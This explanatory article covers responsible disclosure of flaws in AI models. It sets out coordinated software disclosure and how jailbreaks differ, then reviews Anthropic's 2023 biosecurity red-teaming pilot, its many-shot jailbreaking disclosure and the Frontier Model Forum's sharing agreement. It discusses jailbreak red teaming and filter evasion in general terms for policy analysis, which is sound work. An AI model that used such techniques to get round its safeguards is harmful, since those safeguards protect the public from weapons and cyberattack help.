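# Responsible disclosure of vulnerabilities in AI models

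## How software flaws are disclosed, and what differs for AI models

Coordinated disclosure is the usual way of handling security flaws in software. Whoever finds a flaw reports it privately to the company that makes the product, the company repairs it, and the details become public after the repair or after an agreed delay. Many companies still call this by its older name, "responsible disclosure". Since 2023, AI developers, academic researchers and governments have been trying to set up something similar for flaws in AI models, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude. Many of these flaws are found through red teaming, which means testing a system as an adversary would, before others find its flaws. A common finding is a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. Safeguards are measures that keep the model from giving harmful help, such as training it to refuse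 or using a separate filter to block requests.

The AI attempts borrow their vocabulary from software security, along with a good many assumptions, so the software practice comes first here.

### Between secrecy and publication

If a person who finds a flaw in somebody else's product keeps quiet, users stay exposed without knowing it, and someone else may find the same flaw and exploit it. Publishing the flaw immediately warns users but also shows attackers how to exploit it, often before a fix exists. In the 1990s, researchers tired of vendors ignoring their reports posted full details on open mailing lists such as Bugtraq, and vendors accused them of arming criminals.

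Coordinated disclosure came out of that quarrel. It gives the vendor a limited time to fix a flaw before the details are made public. Steve Christey and Chris Wysopal wrote down an early version in 2002, and two international standards now cover the subject. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), a group at Carnegie Mellon University that has coordinated disclosures since 1988, describes the practice at length in *The CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (2017). CERT/CC calls disclosure a "wicked problem" and says that no formula minimises the harm, short of not creating the vulnerability.

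### One bug and its ninety days

A hypothetical bug illustrates the steps in disclosing a software flaw. A company sells a program that clinics run on their own servers to store scanned documents. A security researcher testing her own copy finds that a receptionist's login can open files that only doctors should see.

CERT/CC has a name for each role in the disclosure process. The researcher is the finder, and also the reporter because she reports the flaw herself. The company is the vendor. The clinics are users of the program and also its "deployers", because they have to install any fix the vendor makes.

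On day 0 she writes to the vendor's security address. Her report includes the version she tested, the steps that open the file, and the date she intends to publish, 90 days later. Ninety days is the usual allowance, according to Tech Brew's *The Mythos black box opens*, though some finders give less. The report starts the embargo, during which both sides keep the flaw from the public.

By day 10, an analyst at the vendor has followed her steps on a test server and seen the file open, confirming the flaw. The analyst then has to decide what priority to give it. If a vendor is new to handling vulnerability reports, the case may stall before this point. CERT/CC compares these vendors' reactions to the stages of grief, starting with denial and anger.

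Over the next two months the developers add the missing permission check, look for the same mistake elsewhere in the program and test the new version. The researcher repeats her steps and confirms that she can no longer open the file, a check that CERT/CC lists among the reporter's tasks. On day 75 the vendor releases the patch with a public advisory, which names the affected versions and tells clinics what to do. The researcher publishes her own account, perhaps holding back the technical detail for a few more weeks. The clinics still have to install the patch, and any that delay are at greater risk than before, because anyone can now read about the flaw in their servers.

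If the vendor never answers, or if many vendors use the same faulty component in their products, the researcher can bring in a coordinator, a third party such as CERT/CC that passes the report to every affected vendor and manages its publication. If criminals are already exploiting the flaw, CERT/CC treats that as a strong reason to speed up. If there is no patch by day 90, the researcher has to choose between giving the vendor more time and publishing anyway. The deadline only puts pressure on vendors if researchers sometimes publish without a patch, but CERT/CC warns that announcing a problem without a remedy can give attackers the advantage.

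The researcher also takes a legal risk by reporting a flaw, since the vendor could treat her testing as a break-in. In a joint guide, CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, urges suppliers to run disclosure programmes in which researchers can report "without fear of undue legal action or retaliation". A safe harbor is a promise not to sue or ban people who test in good faith and within stated rules. Some vendors also pay for reports, an arrangement called a bug bounty.

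### CVE numbers and CVSS scores

During disclosure, the bug gets a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) number, such as CVE-2023-29374, so that the vendor, the press and a clinic's IT staff can be sure they mean the same bug. MITRE, a US non-profit, has run the list since 1999 and authorises other organisations to issue numbers in their own areas. According to *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024), a full entry in the US National Vulnerability Database now also contains a standard product name (so that IT staff can check whether they run the product), a standard label for the type of weakness, and a severity score.

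That score comes from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), maintained by FIRST, a global association of security teams. An analyst answers a fixed set of questions, including whether an attacker can reach the flaw over a network, whether the attack needs a login, and how badly it damages the system's confidentiality, integrity or availability. A formula turns the answers into a number from 0 to 10, where 7.0 to 8.9 counts as high and 9.0 or above as critical. The clinic bug works over a network, is easy to exploit, needs an ordinary login, and exposes files without changing them. Under CVSS version 3.1, those answers give about 2.8 points for ease of exploitation and 3.6 for impact, which the formula adds and rounds up to 6.5, a medium score.

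CISA, the sole sponsor of the CVE programme, wants AI companies to be more involved in it. Lindsey Cerkovnik, who leads the agency's work on coordinated disclosure, said that companies like OpenAI and Anthropic "should be better represented" in the programme (Infosecurity Magazine, *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA*, 2026).

### Flaws that AI finds in other software

Much of the recent news about AI and vulnerability disclosure is about AI systems that find flaws in ordinary software, which is a separate matter. A missing permission check is the same bug whether a person or a model finds it, so the process for the clinic program still applies, though under far more strain. By 2 November 2026, Anthropic (2026) had used its Claude models to find and disclose 5,087 vulnerabilities in 680 open-source projects, and it knew of patches for 629.

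In *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, Anthropic says it will aim to publish critical and high-severity findings after 30 days and all others after 45, or when a patch is released, if that is sooner. For flaws that attackers are already exploiting, the target is 7 days. These deadlines apply to reports made from 1 January 2027, and the company's 90-day deadline holds until then. In its *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025), OpenAI does not commit to a fixed timetable and usually waits for the vendor's consent.

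The subject from here on is flaws in the models themselves.

### When the flaw is in a model

The definition of a software vulnerability fits some AI flaws better than others. The CVE programme counts a flaw as a vulnerability only if it harms the confidentiality, integrity or availability of some component. A flaw that lets a hidden instruction in an email make an AI assistant leak its user's files fits well enough, and it hardly matters whether the cause was bad code or a model that followed the wrong instruction. A jailbreak that gets a chatbot to explain how to make a nerve agent fits badly, because no data has leaked, the service is still up, and the model works as it did before.

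People who work on AI disclosure therefore tend to use the broader word "flaw". *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines a flaw as conditions or behaviours that allow the violation of an explicit or implicit policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects. In this scheme, a vulnerability is a flaw that someone could exploit to cause an incident, and an incident is an event in which the harm, loss or violation has already occurred. The definition of a flaw is close to existing software practice, since CERT/CC defines an ordinary software vulnerability in nearly the same words, except that the policy must be a security policy.

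The CVE list contains few flaws in AI models themselves. In 2024, Cattell and colleagues named just two machine-learning entries. One is essentially a conventional flaw that lets an attacker run code on someone else's machine through a language model. The other, from 2019, concerns Proofpoint's email-security product. An attacker who collected enough of the product's scores could train a copy of its model and use the copy to look for messages that would get through. CERT/CC published a notice about a flaw in Cylance's malware detector, but that flaw received no CVE number. Many more entries have some connection to AI. *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs* (Maugeri, 2025) sorts those from 2021 to 2025, separating attacks on models from problems in the surrounding software supply chain. Maugeri considers it an open question whether the list can adequately capture AI vulnerabilities.

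CERT/CC has worked on this question longer than most. Spring, Galyardt and colleagues at the centre (2021) asked what would follow if machine-learning flaws got CVE numbers. One of them, Allen Householder, and other colleagues later described the centre's experience in *Lessons Learned in Coordinated Disclosure for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Systems* (2024).

#### Repairing a model

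A developer could point to the line where the clinic program's one missing check belonged, but a language model has no such line to correct because its behaviour comes from billions of numerical values, called weights, that are adjusted during training. Cattell and colleagues list the possible remedies as retraining the model, modifying its architecture or redefining its purpose. Developers can also leave the model unchanged and filter requests before they reach it. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, warned in 2022 that patches for machine-learning systems can be costly and only partial, and that some systems stay vulnerable regardless. A filter may miss a harmful request once it is reworded, and one strict enough to catch every wording will also block legitimate questions from chemistry students.

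Some of this is also true of other products. CERT/CC describes internet-connected devices that need a firmware upgrade or even physical replacement to be repaired, if they are repaired at all. A model flaw can also be easy to address when the system around the model can be changed. The Proofpoint flaw, for example, had a fairly simple remedy, limiting the information the product gave out.

Most AI companies run their models on their own servers, so like other cloud providers they can change the product for every customer at once, without waiting for anyone to install an update. This makes it easier for them to release a fix than it was for the clinic program's vendor, but it is hard to show that the fix worked.

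#### Reproducing a flaw

A jailbreak may work on one attempt and fail on the next, because model outputs are usually partly random. If a technique succeeds on 5% of attempts, an analyst at the company who tries it ten times has about a 60% chance of seeing no successes (0.95 to the tenth power is 0.60) and may well close the report as invalid. An attacker who tries it a hundred times has a better than 99% chance of at least one success. To be 95% confident that a fix has reduced the success rate below 1%, the analyst needs about 300 attempts in a row without a success. Even then, the result applies only to the wording tested, not to other wordings that attackers may try.

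Cattell and colleagues add that a model often has no clear line between an exploited and a non-exploited state. They give the example of a spam filter, which everyone expects to miss some messages. A report of one missed message is therefore of little use, and even thousands of misses may only call for new training data, but a report of an easy way to get any message past the filter is useful. At the other extreme, some outputs are unacceptable to a developer even once. Where other failures fall between these extremes has to be judged case by case.

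Ordinary software also has bugs that appear only intermittently. A race condition, in which two operations interfere with each other only at certain timings, may take thousands of runs to reproduce. But once developers understand the bug, they can tell from the code whether it can occur, whereas nobody has yet found a way to tell from a large model's weights whether a given failure can occur.

Flaws in hosted models are also harder for outsiders to verify. Anyone who doubts the advisory about the clinic program can install the old version and test it, but customers of a hosted model often cannot tell which version they are using, and after the company changes it, nobody outside can reproduce the flaw. Other cloud software has the same weakness, and Cattell and colleagues note that CVE numbers for cloud services are rare. The public therefore has to take the company's word on whether there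 was a flaw, how large it was, and whether it is gone.

#### Copies that stay in circulation

Some developers publish a model's weights so that anyone can download and run it. Later fixes don't reach copies that have already been downloaded. Old versions of ordinary software remain in use in the same way, and attackers exploit them.

A clinic installs a software patch because the flaw puts the clinic at risk. But someone who runs a downloaded AI model to get help with a weapon is both the user and the attacker, and has no reason to install an update that would make the model refuse. An embargo on publishing the flaw also does little for those copies, since they will stay unpatched however long it lasts. It may still be worth having if the developer can use the time to strengthen the next release, or if other companies' hosted models share the flaw.

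#### Dangerous evidence

To prove that a jailbreak works, the person who found it may have to give the company the model's harmful answer. If the answer concerns chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons, it is the best evidence that the model gave real help, but the company needs someone qualified to judge whether it is correct. If the jailbreak produces sexual images of children, the report itself may be a crime. Child-safety experts told Longpre and colleagues they worried that people reporting flaws would accidentally distribute illegal material. Longpre and colleagues treat this as a strict-liability problem, meaning that good intentions may be no defence.

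Working attack code for the clinic program is also dangerous in the wrong hands, but it becomes less dangerous as clinics install the patch, so the software process can end in full publication. Instructions for growing a pathogen, however, remain just as useful after a chatbot stops giving them out. The embargo on such evidence may never end, and the public may get only a summary it cannot check.

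#### What the answer adds

CVSS, a severity score for software flaws, measures what an attack does to a system. The harm from a jailbreak depends instead on how much the answer adds to what the same person could get elsewhere, such as from a search engine, a textbook or another company's model. A jailbreak adds little harm if rival models give the same answer to anyone who asks. The same technique could be serious on a model far more capable than its rivals, though it would become less so as they caught up.

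In software, too, a second way into a server that is already open is of little use to an attacker. A CVSS base score doesn't compare a flaw with what an attacker could already do, and for most bugs this omission doesn't matter. But the severity of a jailbreak depends almost entirely on that comparison, which is one reason for the recent work on a separate severity scale.

#### One technique, several companies

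A jailbreak that works on one company's model may well work on others. Longpre and colleagues use the term "universal flaws" for flaws that affect many systems at once. (A universal jailbreak, by contrast, is a single jailbreak that works across a wide range of harmful requests, possibly on only one model.) Companies that receive a report do not pass it on by default, so the finder has to write to each affected company.

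The software industry has long experience with shared flaws, because a single faulty library can be part of hundreds of products. According to CERT/CC, these cases are hard because many parties might need to talk to each other (ten parties make 45 pairs) and because a leak becomes more likely as an embargo covers more people. But a library usually has a maintainer, who can write one patch for everyone to adopt. When a jailbreak exploits something common to the way companies train their models, there is no such maintainer, and each company must work out its own defence.

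CERT/CC met this problem before chatbots were common, when it published notice VU#425163 about classifiers that learn by gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting a model's weights step by step to reduce its errors. An attacker can make any such classifier give a wrong answer by subtly altering its input. It was unclear whom a coordinator should tell. The people who devised the algorithm had not put it into anyone's product, and writing another paper would not repair the products that used it. CERT/CC also could not easily find out which products those were. Its staff concluded that the traditional arrangement, in which the vendor is the party best suited to fix the problem, may not suit at least some flaws in AI. They still kept coordinating such cases, and in 2025 issued a notice about jailbreaks that worked on several companies' models.

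The most capable language models come from only a few developers, so these developers can tell one another about vulnerabilities directly instead of going through a coordinator. In *Reporting structure for vulnerabilities*, Anthropic argues that model developers need a process for disclosing to each other the significant risks they find and ways to reduce them.

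## Anthropic's 2023 pilot for sharing red-teaming findings

Anthropic announced the pilot on 26 July 2023, near the end of a post called *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety*. Most of the post describes a project in which biosecurity experts tested whether the company's model could help someone make a biological weapon. Anthropic considered the detailed results too sensitive to publish but thought other developers and some government agencies should have them, and the pilot was a way to share findings of this kind with them. Very little about how it worked has become public.

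### The biology project

In the six months before the post, Anthropic spent more than 150 hours (about six a week) with people it called top biosecurity experts. It didn't name them or say how many there were. According to Anthropic's *Prioritising research on risks posed by AI*, a former UK government official on its technical staff led the work. The official was starting a new team to continue it.

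The experts and Anthropic's staff first had to decide what would count as dangerous. One alarming answer is rarely enough to hurt anybody, because making a weapon requires correctly combining many accurate pieces of information. So they defined which information was dangerous, how someone would have to combine it, and how accurate and frequent the model's answers would need to be. According to a case study Anthropic contributed to *What is Red Teaming?* (2023), they also looked for the barriers that normally stop people from doing this kind of harm, and chose tasks that would show whether the model could help someone past them. The paper was published by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI had founded in July 2023.

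The experts then questioned the model at length. Anthropic's staff taught them how to jailbreak it and gave them a secure interface without the monitoring and enforcement tools that ran on the public version. The results therefore concern the information the model could provide, which an ordinary customer would have had a harder time extracting. The company also turned the experts' knowledge into automated tests that it could rerun on later models.

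The model could sometimes produce detailed, accurate information at an expert's level. This didn't happen often in most of the areas studied, but it did in some, which Anthropic has not named. Larger models seemed more capable than smaller ones, and the company expected access to tools to add to the problem. It concluded that a model without safeguards could speed up someone's efforts to misuse biology, compared with having only the internet, and could let that person do things they otherwise couldn't. Both effects were probably small in 2023 but growing fairly fast. Anthropic worried that the risks might become real within two to three years, "rather than five or more", if nobody did anything about them.

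It's hard for an outsider to judge that forecast, because Anthropic published no figures from its tests. It had also left the most relevant experiment, measuring how much a model speeds someone up compared with a search engine, for future work. The forecast seems to have rested on the experts' judgement and on the observation that bigger models did better. In the Forum paper three months later, Anthropic kept the timeframe of two to three years but made the claim more cautious by attributing the speed-up to future generations of models and leaving out the claim about people doing things they otherwise couldn't.

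Some evidence on the 2023 forecast came in 2025, less than two years after it was made. In *Strategic warning for AI risk*, Anthropic described small controlled studies of tasks related to weaponisation. In one study, novices using its latest model did somewhat better than those without a model. But even the best plan from a participant with a model contained critical mistakes that would have made it fail in the real world, and experts who tested the model in separate work reached mixed conclusions. These results give some support to the direction of the forecast, but rather less to its date.

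Anthropic had also found two ways to reduce the risk. Fairly simple changes to training reduced the number of harmful answers by making the model better at telling harmful uses of biology from harmless ones. Filters made it harder to collect the long series of expert answers that a weapon would require. Both measures were already running on the public model when the post appeared, so Anthropic had at least partly fixed the problem before disclosing it. Anthropic did not say how well either measure worked.

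### Who counted as a stakeholder

In the clinic example, a researcher found the flaw and a vendor had to fix it. In the pilot, Anthropic was both the finder and the vendor, and had already put in its own fixes. The remaining reason to disclose the findings privately was that other companies' models might well contain the same biological knowledge. A developer would receive a report it had not asked for, describing a problem found in a rival's product and suggesting a fix.

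Anthropic discussed sharing its findings only briefly, in scattered parts of the post. It wrote that it was briefing "government and labs" on the details. It also wrote that it was "establishing" a disclosure process through which labs and other stakeholders could report risks and mitigations to "other relevant actors", but in the last paragraph it described itself as "piloting a responsible disclosure process between stakeholders in the community". Anthropic didn't explain the difference, though it may have been running a trial version while it worked out the permanent one.

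Anthropic did not define "stakeholders", so the meaning has to be inferred from the rest of its post. Labs are the clearest example, since Anthropic wanted developers to share what they learned with "responsible industry developers", who could then add safeguards to their own models. It did not say who would decide which developers were responsible. It also mentioned "select government agencies" without naming any. It hoped that new, impartial organisations would be set up to test models for national security risks, with proper protection for sensitive information, and it invited labs and potential evaluators to get in touch.

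This list does not include the public, the people who use the models, or most independent researchers. A university biologist who found the same weakness in Claude would have had no obvious part in the process unless Anthropic had already brought her in as an expert or she belonged to one of the new testing organisations. The post gave no instructions for submitting a finding beyond the general invitation to make contact.

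Anthropic warned that if developers published the weights of sufficiently capable models, bad actors could probably extract harmful biological knowledge from smaller models adapted from them. Developers that publish weights arguably needed the red-teaming findings most, because they could not add safeguards to copies already downloaded. Anthropic did not say whether it had briefed them.

### Promises in Washington and London

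On 21 July, five days before the post, Anthropic and six other companies made voluntary commitments at the White House. Two of the eight commitments in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) cover how findings are shared.

In the second commitment, the companies agreed to "work toward" sharing information with one another and with governments about safety risks, dangerous capabilities and attempts to get around safeguards. They also promised to set up or join a forum for developing common standards. The forum "can" help members share information about new risks, but it was not required to. A company could therefore join a forum, share no findings, and still reasonably claim to be keeping the commitment.

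In the fourth commitment, which covers reports from outside, the companies promised either to offer bounties, contests or prizes for the responsible disclosure of weaknesses such as unsafe behaviours, or to add AI systems to their existing bug bounties. The promise of new bounties covered only models more powerful than any then on the market, which excluded GPT-4 and Claude 2.

Anthropic's pilot belongs with the second commitment because it helped companies talk to each other but gave outsiders no new way to report anything. This became clearer in the autumn, when the British government asked about outsiders and Anthropic replied by describing the pilot.

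Before hosting the AI Safety Summit in November 2023, the UK government asked several leading companies to publish their safety policies in nine areas. It collected seven companies' replies on 27 October in *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023). One of the nine areas was a "reporting structure for vulnerabilities", which the government said "enables outsiders to identify safety and security issues". In its fuller guidance, the government called for clear, publicly described processes for receiving reports about model vulnerabilities, according to *How are voluntary commitments on vulnerability reporting*, a February 2024 check of what companies had set up. None of this was compulsory, and the government stressed in a companion paper that it was not mandating any particular combination of policies.

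Under this heading, Anthropic argued for a disclosure process between developers. It wrote that the White House commitments had highlighted the importance of such a process and that "we are piloting this process with other AI labs". This is its most specific statement about who took part. The July post had included government agencies and possible evaluators among the stakeholders, but here Anthropic mentions only labs.

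The company also admitted that nobody yet knew what good practice looked like. It committed to experimenting and to sharing what it learned "with governments and other labs". This promise did not extend to the public, so Anthropic could have kept it in full without publishing anything it learned from the pilot.

### One week in October

Two days before the British government published the replies, the four founding members of the Frontier Model Forum issued a joint statement, which OpenAI posted as *Frontier Model Forum updates* (2023). It mainly announced a new executive director and a research fund, but the companies also said they were "developing a new responsible disclosure process". Frontier labs would use the process to share vulnerabilities and potentially dangerous capabilities they had found in their models, along with ways to reduce the risk.

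They added that some member companies had already found "capabilities, trends, and mitigations" related to national security, and that this research could serve as a case study for refining the process. They didn't name the companies, but Anthropic's biology project fits the description well. The Forum released its red-teaming paper, which includes Anthropic's account of the project, on the same day.

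Three descriptions of what may have been the same process appeared within one week. In the joint statement, the four companies said they were developing a process. The paper released alongside it described Anthropic as still establishing one, in almost the same words Anthropic had used in July. In its reply to the British government, Anthropic said it was already piloting one with other labs. Anthropic may have been running an informal trial that the Forum planned to make permanent, but neither has confirmed this.

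In the joint statement, the companies also described their AI Safety Fund as an important part of keeping their White House promise on third-party discovery and reporting. They and several philanthropic partners had together committed more than $10 million to the fund, which was set up to support independent research. A grant may well help a researcher find a flaw, but it doesn't give her a place to report it or any assurance that the company will respond.

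### What can be traced afterwards

Anthropic's best-documented notice to its competitors came the following spring. On 2 April 2024 the company published *Many-shot jailbreaking*, which described a jailbreak that worked on its own models and those of other developers. Anthropic said it had briefed other AI developers in advance and had confidentially shared the details with many researchers at universities and competing companies.

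Anthropic did not say which companies it had told, how long before publication it had told them, or whether any had changed their models in response. It had put some mitigations in place on its own systems and was still working on others. Anthropic said it published before the problem was solved because the technique was simple enough that others would probably find it soon, more researchers working on the problem might produce a fix sooner, and the models of the time did not, in its view, pose truly catastrophic risks.

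This disclosure looks much more like the software practice than the biology project. People who could act on the problem heard about it first, and the full technical details came out afterwards. The early notice went to academics as well as "other AI labs". But Anthropic did not present the notice as part of its pilot, so it shows only that the company was willing to warn its rivals, not which arrangement the pilot used.

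The Frontier Model Forum may have been involved. Its 2025 announcement of an information-sharing agreement between its members, *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, mentioned earlier, preliminary briefings on several jailbreaking vulnerabilities that Anthropic published. The Forum had helped to notify researchers at other firms. The announcement gave no titles or dates, so the vulnerability in the April 2024 paper could have been one of these. It didn't mention the 2023 pilot.

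Anthropic also left the pilot out of its own later accounts. In November 2024, on a web page about its voluntary commitments, Anthropic said it shared information about risks with the Frontier Model Forum, the British and American AI safety institutes, academics and other experts. The list was much the same when the company updated the page in August 2025 and July 2026, and the pilot isn't in any of the three versions. The most likely explanation is that the Forum's work replaced the pilot, but the pilot could also have ended without producing much.

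According to OODA Loop's *Anthropic quietly removes Biden-era AI policy commitments from its website*, the watchdog group The Midas Project noticed in early 2025 that several of the White House commitments were missing from the site, including the pledge to share information on managing AI risks across industry and government. The August 2025 version of the page still had a section describing what the company shared.

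More than three years after the announcement, this is what Anthropic has never made public about the pilot:

- the rules, including what a participant had to report, how quickly, and what the recipient could do with it
- the names of the other labs, or even how many there were
- which government agencies it briefed on the biology findings
- how many reports anyone sent, and whether any came from a company other than Anthropic
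- whether a report led another developer to change its model
- when the pilot ended, and what the company learned from it

Anthropic has not published a policy with deadlines for the pilot, although it has one for the bugs Claude finds in other people's software.

### Was a closed circle the right choice?

There are good reasons to keep biology findings among a few trusted parties. As with any evidence about CBRN weapons, the details stay dangerous after the model has been fixed. The public also can't do much with them, since users of a hosted model, unlike the clinics, have no patch to install. And a company that reports a weakness in its own product gives its competitors something to use against it, so it will probably be more candid if the report stays private.

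*Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien, Ee and colleagues, 2024) makes a similar case for early, private warnings. It proposes a process for telling developers, US government agencies and other private companies about AI capabilities that could serve either attack or defence. The process centres on an information clearinghouse. Unlike an informal arrangement between labs, a clearinghouse could track who had reported what and notice when nobody was reporting.

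Without such a body, outsiders cannot tell whether the circle worked. Wang, Huang and colleagues point out in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) that the White House created no mechanism to check whether the companies kept their promises. They scored 16 companies on what each had made public by the end of 2024. Anthropic got full marks on all four measures of information sharing. Nine of the 16 got credit for sharing non-public information with other companies, but only Anthropic and OpenAI got credit for sharing it with government, because of agreements that let the US AI Safety Institute test their models.

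These scores are weaker evidence than they look. Amazon, for example, earned its point for sharing with other companies by belonging to the Frontier Model Forum, which exists partly for that purpose. A company could belong to the forum without ever sharing a finding through it.

A year after the commitments, Grant Fergusson of EPIC, a digital policy group, told Transformer for *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* that even where companies said they had done thorough red teaming, "we don't actually know the results". He thought the companies had created the appearance of responsible development but had not followed through on much of it.

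Secrecy also makes it hard to tell which developers were left out. Meta signed the White House commitments in July 2023 and publishes the weights of its Llama models, but it only joined the Forum in May 2024. If the pilot ran mainly among the Forum's founders, Meta may have heard nothing for months, even though it was one of the developers to whom Anthropic's warning about open models was most relevant. Anthropic may instead have briefed Meta in the first week, but there is no public record of whether it did.

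Wang and colleagues accept that companies sometimes have legitimate reasons to withhold information. A company may need the consent of a government or another firm to reveal what it has shared with them, and some security information is dangerous to publish. But they also argue that companies could release more than they do without disadvantage to themselves, and suggest a public report six months after a commitment, stating what each company has done about it. A one-page report on Anthropic's pilot could have given the number of labs taking part, the number of reports and the number that led to a change, none of which would have helped anyone make a weapon.

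The pilot also did not cover flaws discovered by people outside the participating labs. Researchers still lack a safe and reliable way to tell AI companies about jailbreaks, according to AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*. In its 2023 reply to the British government, Anthropic offered only the process between labs under the heading meant for outsiders. It has since added bug bounties and an email address for safety reports.

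## The Frontier Model Forum's information-sharing agreement

Since March 2025, six large American AI companies have had a formal agreement for sharing information about flaws in their models. They share it through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body launched in July 2023, on the same day Anthropic announced its pilot. The public knows who takes part, what they can share and what a recipient may do with it, which is more than it learned about the pilot, but not how much the companies have shared or what they fixed as a result.

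### Six members

The Forum is a non-profit under the US tax category for business associations. Its members fund it through fees and supply its board, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Our mission*. It took in $3 million in its 2025 financial year, up from $2 million the year before (Frontier Model Forum, *Annual Report FY 2024-2025*, 2025), which are very small sums for companies as large as its members.

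The Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* page lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. To join, a company must show that it can build or deploy frontier models (roughly, the most capable general-purpose ones) at scale. It also needs a documented record of safety work and a clear intention to contribute to the Forum.

### What the members can share

In the year before the agreement, the Forum worked with its members' experts and lawyers to settle what they could share and under what legal protections. It also practised sharing material that members were publishing anyway. Besides the briefings on Anthropic's jailbreaks, it helped notify researchers at other firms about OpenAI's threat intelligence reports, which describe how people misuse the company's models.

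The agreement is voluntary, so no member has to send anything. When the Forum announced it, only members could take part. It covers major risks to national security and public safety, chiefly CBRN weapons and advanced cyberattacks, and sorts what members may share into three categories:

- Vulnerabilities are weaknesses that could compromise a frontier model's safety, security or intended functioning. Jailbreaks belong here, and so does data poisoning, in which someone plants harmful examples in the data a model learns from.
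- Threats are attempts to get into a model without permission or to manipulate it. One company might warn the others about a hacking group and the internet addresses it uses.
- Capabilities of concern are things a model can do that could cause large-scale harm to society, such as helping someone develop a biological weapon.

Anthropic's 2023 biology findings would count as a capability of concern because the worry was about the model's knowledge, while the jailbreak Anthropic described in April 2024 would count as a vulnerability.

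Many serious flaws fall outside the agreement. If a company found that long conversations made its chatbot encourage users to harm themselves, the agreement would probably not cover the finding, even though rivals' chatbots might have the same flaw. The Frontier Model Forum defends this narrow scope in its May 2026 brief, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*. It wants to connect the teams who build defences against the risks the agreement covers and give them information they can act on. It warns that broader sharing could overwhelm these teams with reports of little value.

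The brief also sets out how recipients may use shared information. A company that learns of a jailbreak may use it to test its own model, improve its filters or look for the same weakness in its systems. It may also generate artificial training examples from it to correct a known safety gap. Every use must serve safety or security, so a company may not use a rival's report just to build a better product. This rule could be hard to enforce, because a model that gets better at distinguishing chemistry students from people planning a poisoning also becomes more useful to the students, and the Forum has not explained how it checks compliance.

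The Forum also describes no duty to repair a shared flaw, no deadline and no date for making the details public. Under the rules made public so far, a member that does nothing about a warning therefore faces no pressure like the clinic vendor's 90-day deadline.

### Why rivals need legal cover

In the United States, competitors may not make agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. If they exchange sensitive commercial information, such as prices or product plans, a court may treat the exchange as evidence of such an agreement. Sharing a jailbreak report is different from sharing prices, but the discussion around it can also create antitrust risk. For example, two companies might learn that one technique gets past the safeguards on both their models and agree to hold back a new feature until they have a fix. That may be the safest course, but a prosecutor could see it as an agreement not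 to compete.

Sharing vulnerability reports can also put intellectual property at risk. A useful report may reveal how a company's filter works, what data the company trained it on, or what an unreleased model can do. These are often trade secrets, and a company that gives one to a rival without confidentiality terms can lose legal protection for it. The Forum has described its safeguards only in general terms. Its February 2026 *Progress Update* says that the Forum's legal and technical arrangements protect intellectual property and ensure compliance with antitrust law.

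Some legal questions about information sharing remain unresolved. In written testimony to a congressional subcommittee in June 2026, the Forum's executive director, Chris Meserole, said companies needed clear guidance on which security information they could share under antitrust and export-control law (*Testimony of Chris Meserole*, 2026). Export rules can apply even to a conversation inside the United States, because giving controlled technical information to a foreign national can count as an export. Meserole also wanted to know when a government agency might have to make public the information a company had voluntarily given it.

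### The first year

In its February update, the Frontier Model Forum reported that members had "successfully shared" information of the kinds the agreement covers, including security vulnerabilities, repositories of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. A repository could be more useful than a report of a single jailbreak, since a developer can test a new model against the whole collection before release to see which techniques still work. The Forum didn't say how large the repositories were or who had contributed to them.

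The members had also used the channel to work on dual-use prompts, such as a question about how a virus spreads, which could come from either a legitimate researcher or an attacker. They produced guidance on how models should answer these prompts, along with datasets for testing the models. This is arguably a better use of a closed channel than passing on individual jailbreaks, which may stop working within weeks. If companies' models refuse different requests, an attacker has a reason to try each model in turn.

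In the update, the Forum said it planned to pilot sharing with non-member companies, starting with other frontier developers, and to build further channels with governments and others where needed. Meserole calls the arrangement a "side agreement", which suggests that a company could sign it without joining the Forum.

By late November 2026 there was no public sign that this pilot had begun. In its May brief, the Forum said it was still working to include other frontier companies, and it described the sharing among its own six members as a pilot too. Meserole told Congress in June that all the members were party to the agreement, and mentioned no other participant. The Forum's *Publications* page, whose latest entry is from the end of July, lists no announcement of the pilot with other companies. The Forum's *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats*, from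 the autumn, does not mention it either. The pilot may have started quietly with a company that preferred not to be named, but no public evidence supports that.

### Sharing, reporting and responding

In its May brief, the Frontier Model Forum distinguishes between "information sharing", "incident reporting" and "incident response", terms that people often use interchangeably.

| | Information sharing | Incident reporting | Incident response |
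|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Ongoing, usually before any incident | After an incident, within a set period | In real time, once someone identifies an incident |
| Direction | Between all participants | One way, usually from a company to an authority | Depends on the case |
| Who takes part | Companies, researchers and governments | Regulators and oversight bodies | The company's own teams and affected parties |

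The agreement covers information sharing, but not incident reporting or incident response. If a company's testers find a jailbreak that makes its model write working malware, telling the Frontier Model Forum's other members is information sharing. If criminals later use the jailbreak to attack a hospital, the company may have to notify a public authority, which is incident reporting. The company's work to close the criminals' accounts and change the filter is incident response. In slides for a workshop two days after the brief, the Forum stated that it is not involved in mandatory incident reporting.

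The Forum argues that taking part in a sharing scheme should not create a legal duty to report to a regulator, because companies would share less if it did. It would also keep the reporting of near misses and other minor warning signs voluntary, because it says too broad a duty would overwhelm the authorities with reports and discourage early warnings.

This argument has some merit, since an engineer who thinks that every message to a rival might reach a regulator will probably consult a lawyer before writing. But it also suits the companies that fund the Forum. A jailbreak that no criminal has yet used is not an incident, however dangerous it is. If legislators followed this advice and did nothing else, six companies could all know that their models would help with a cyberattack, and none would have to tell any authority until someone carried one out.

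### Catching copiers

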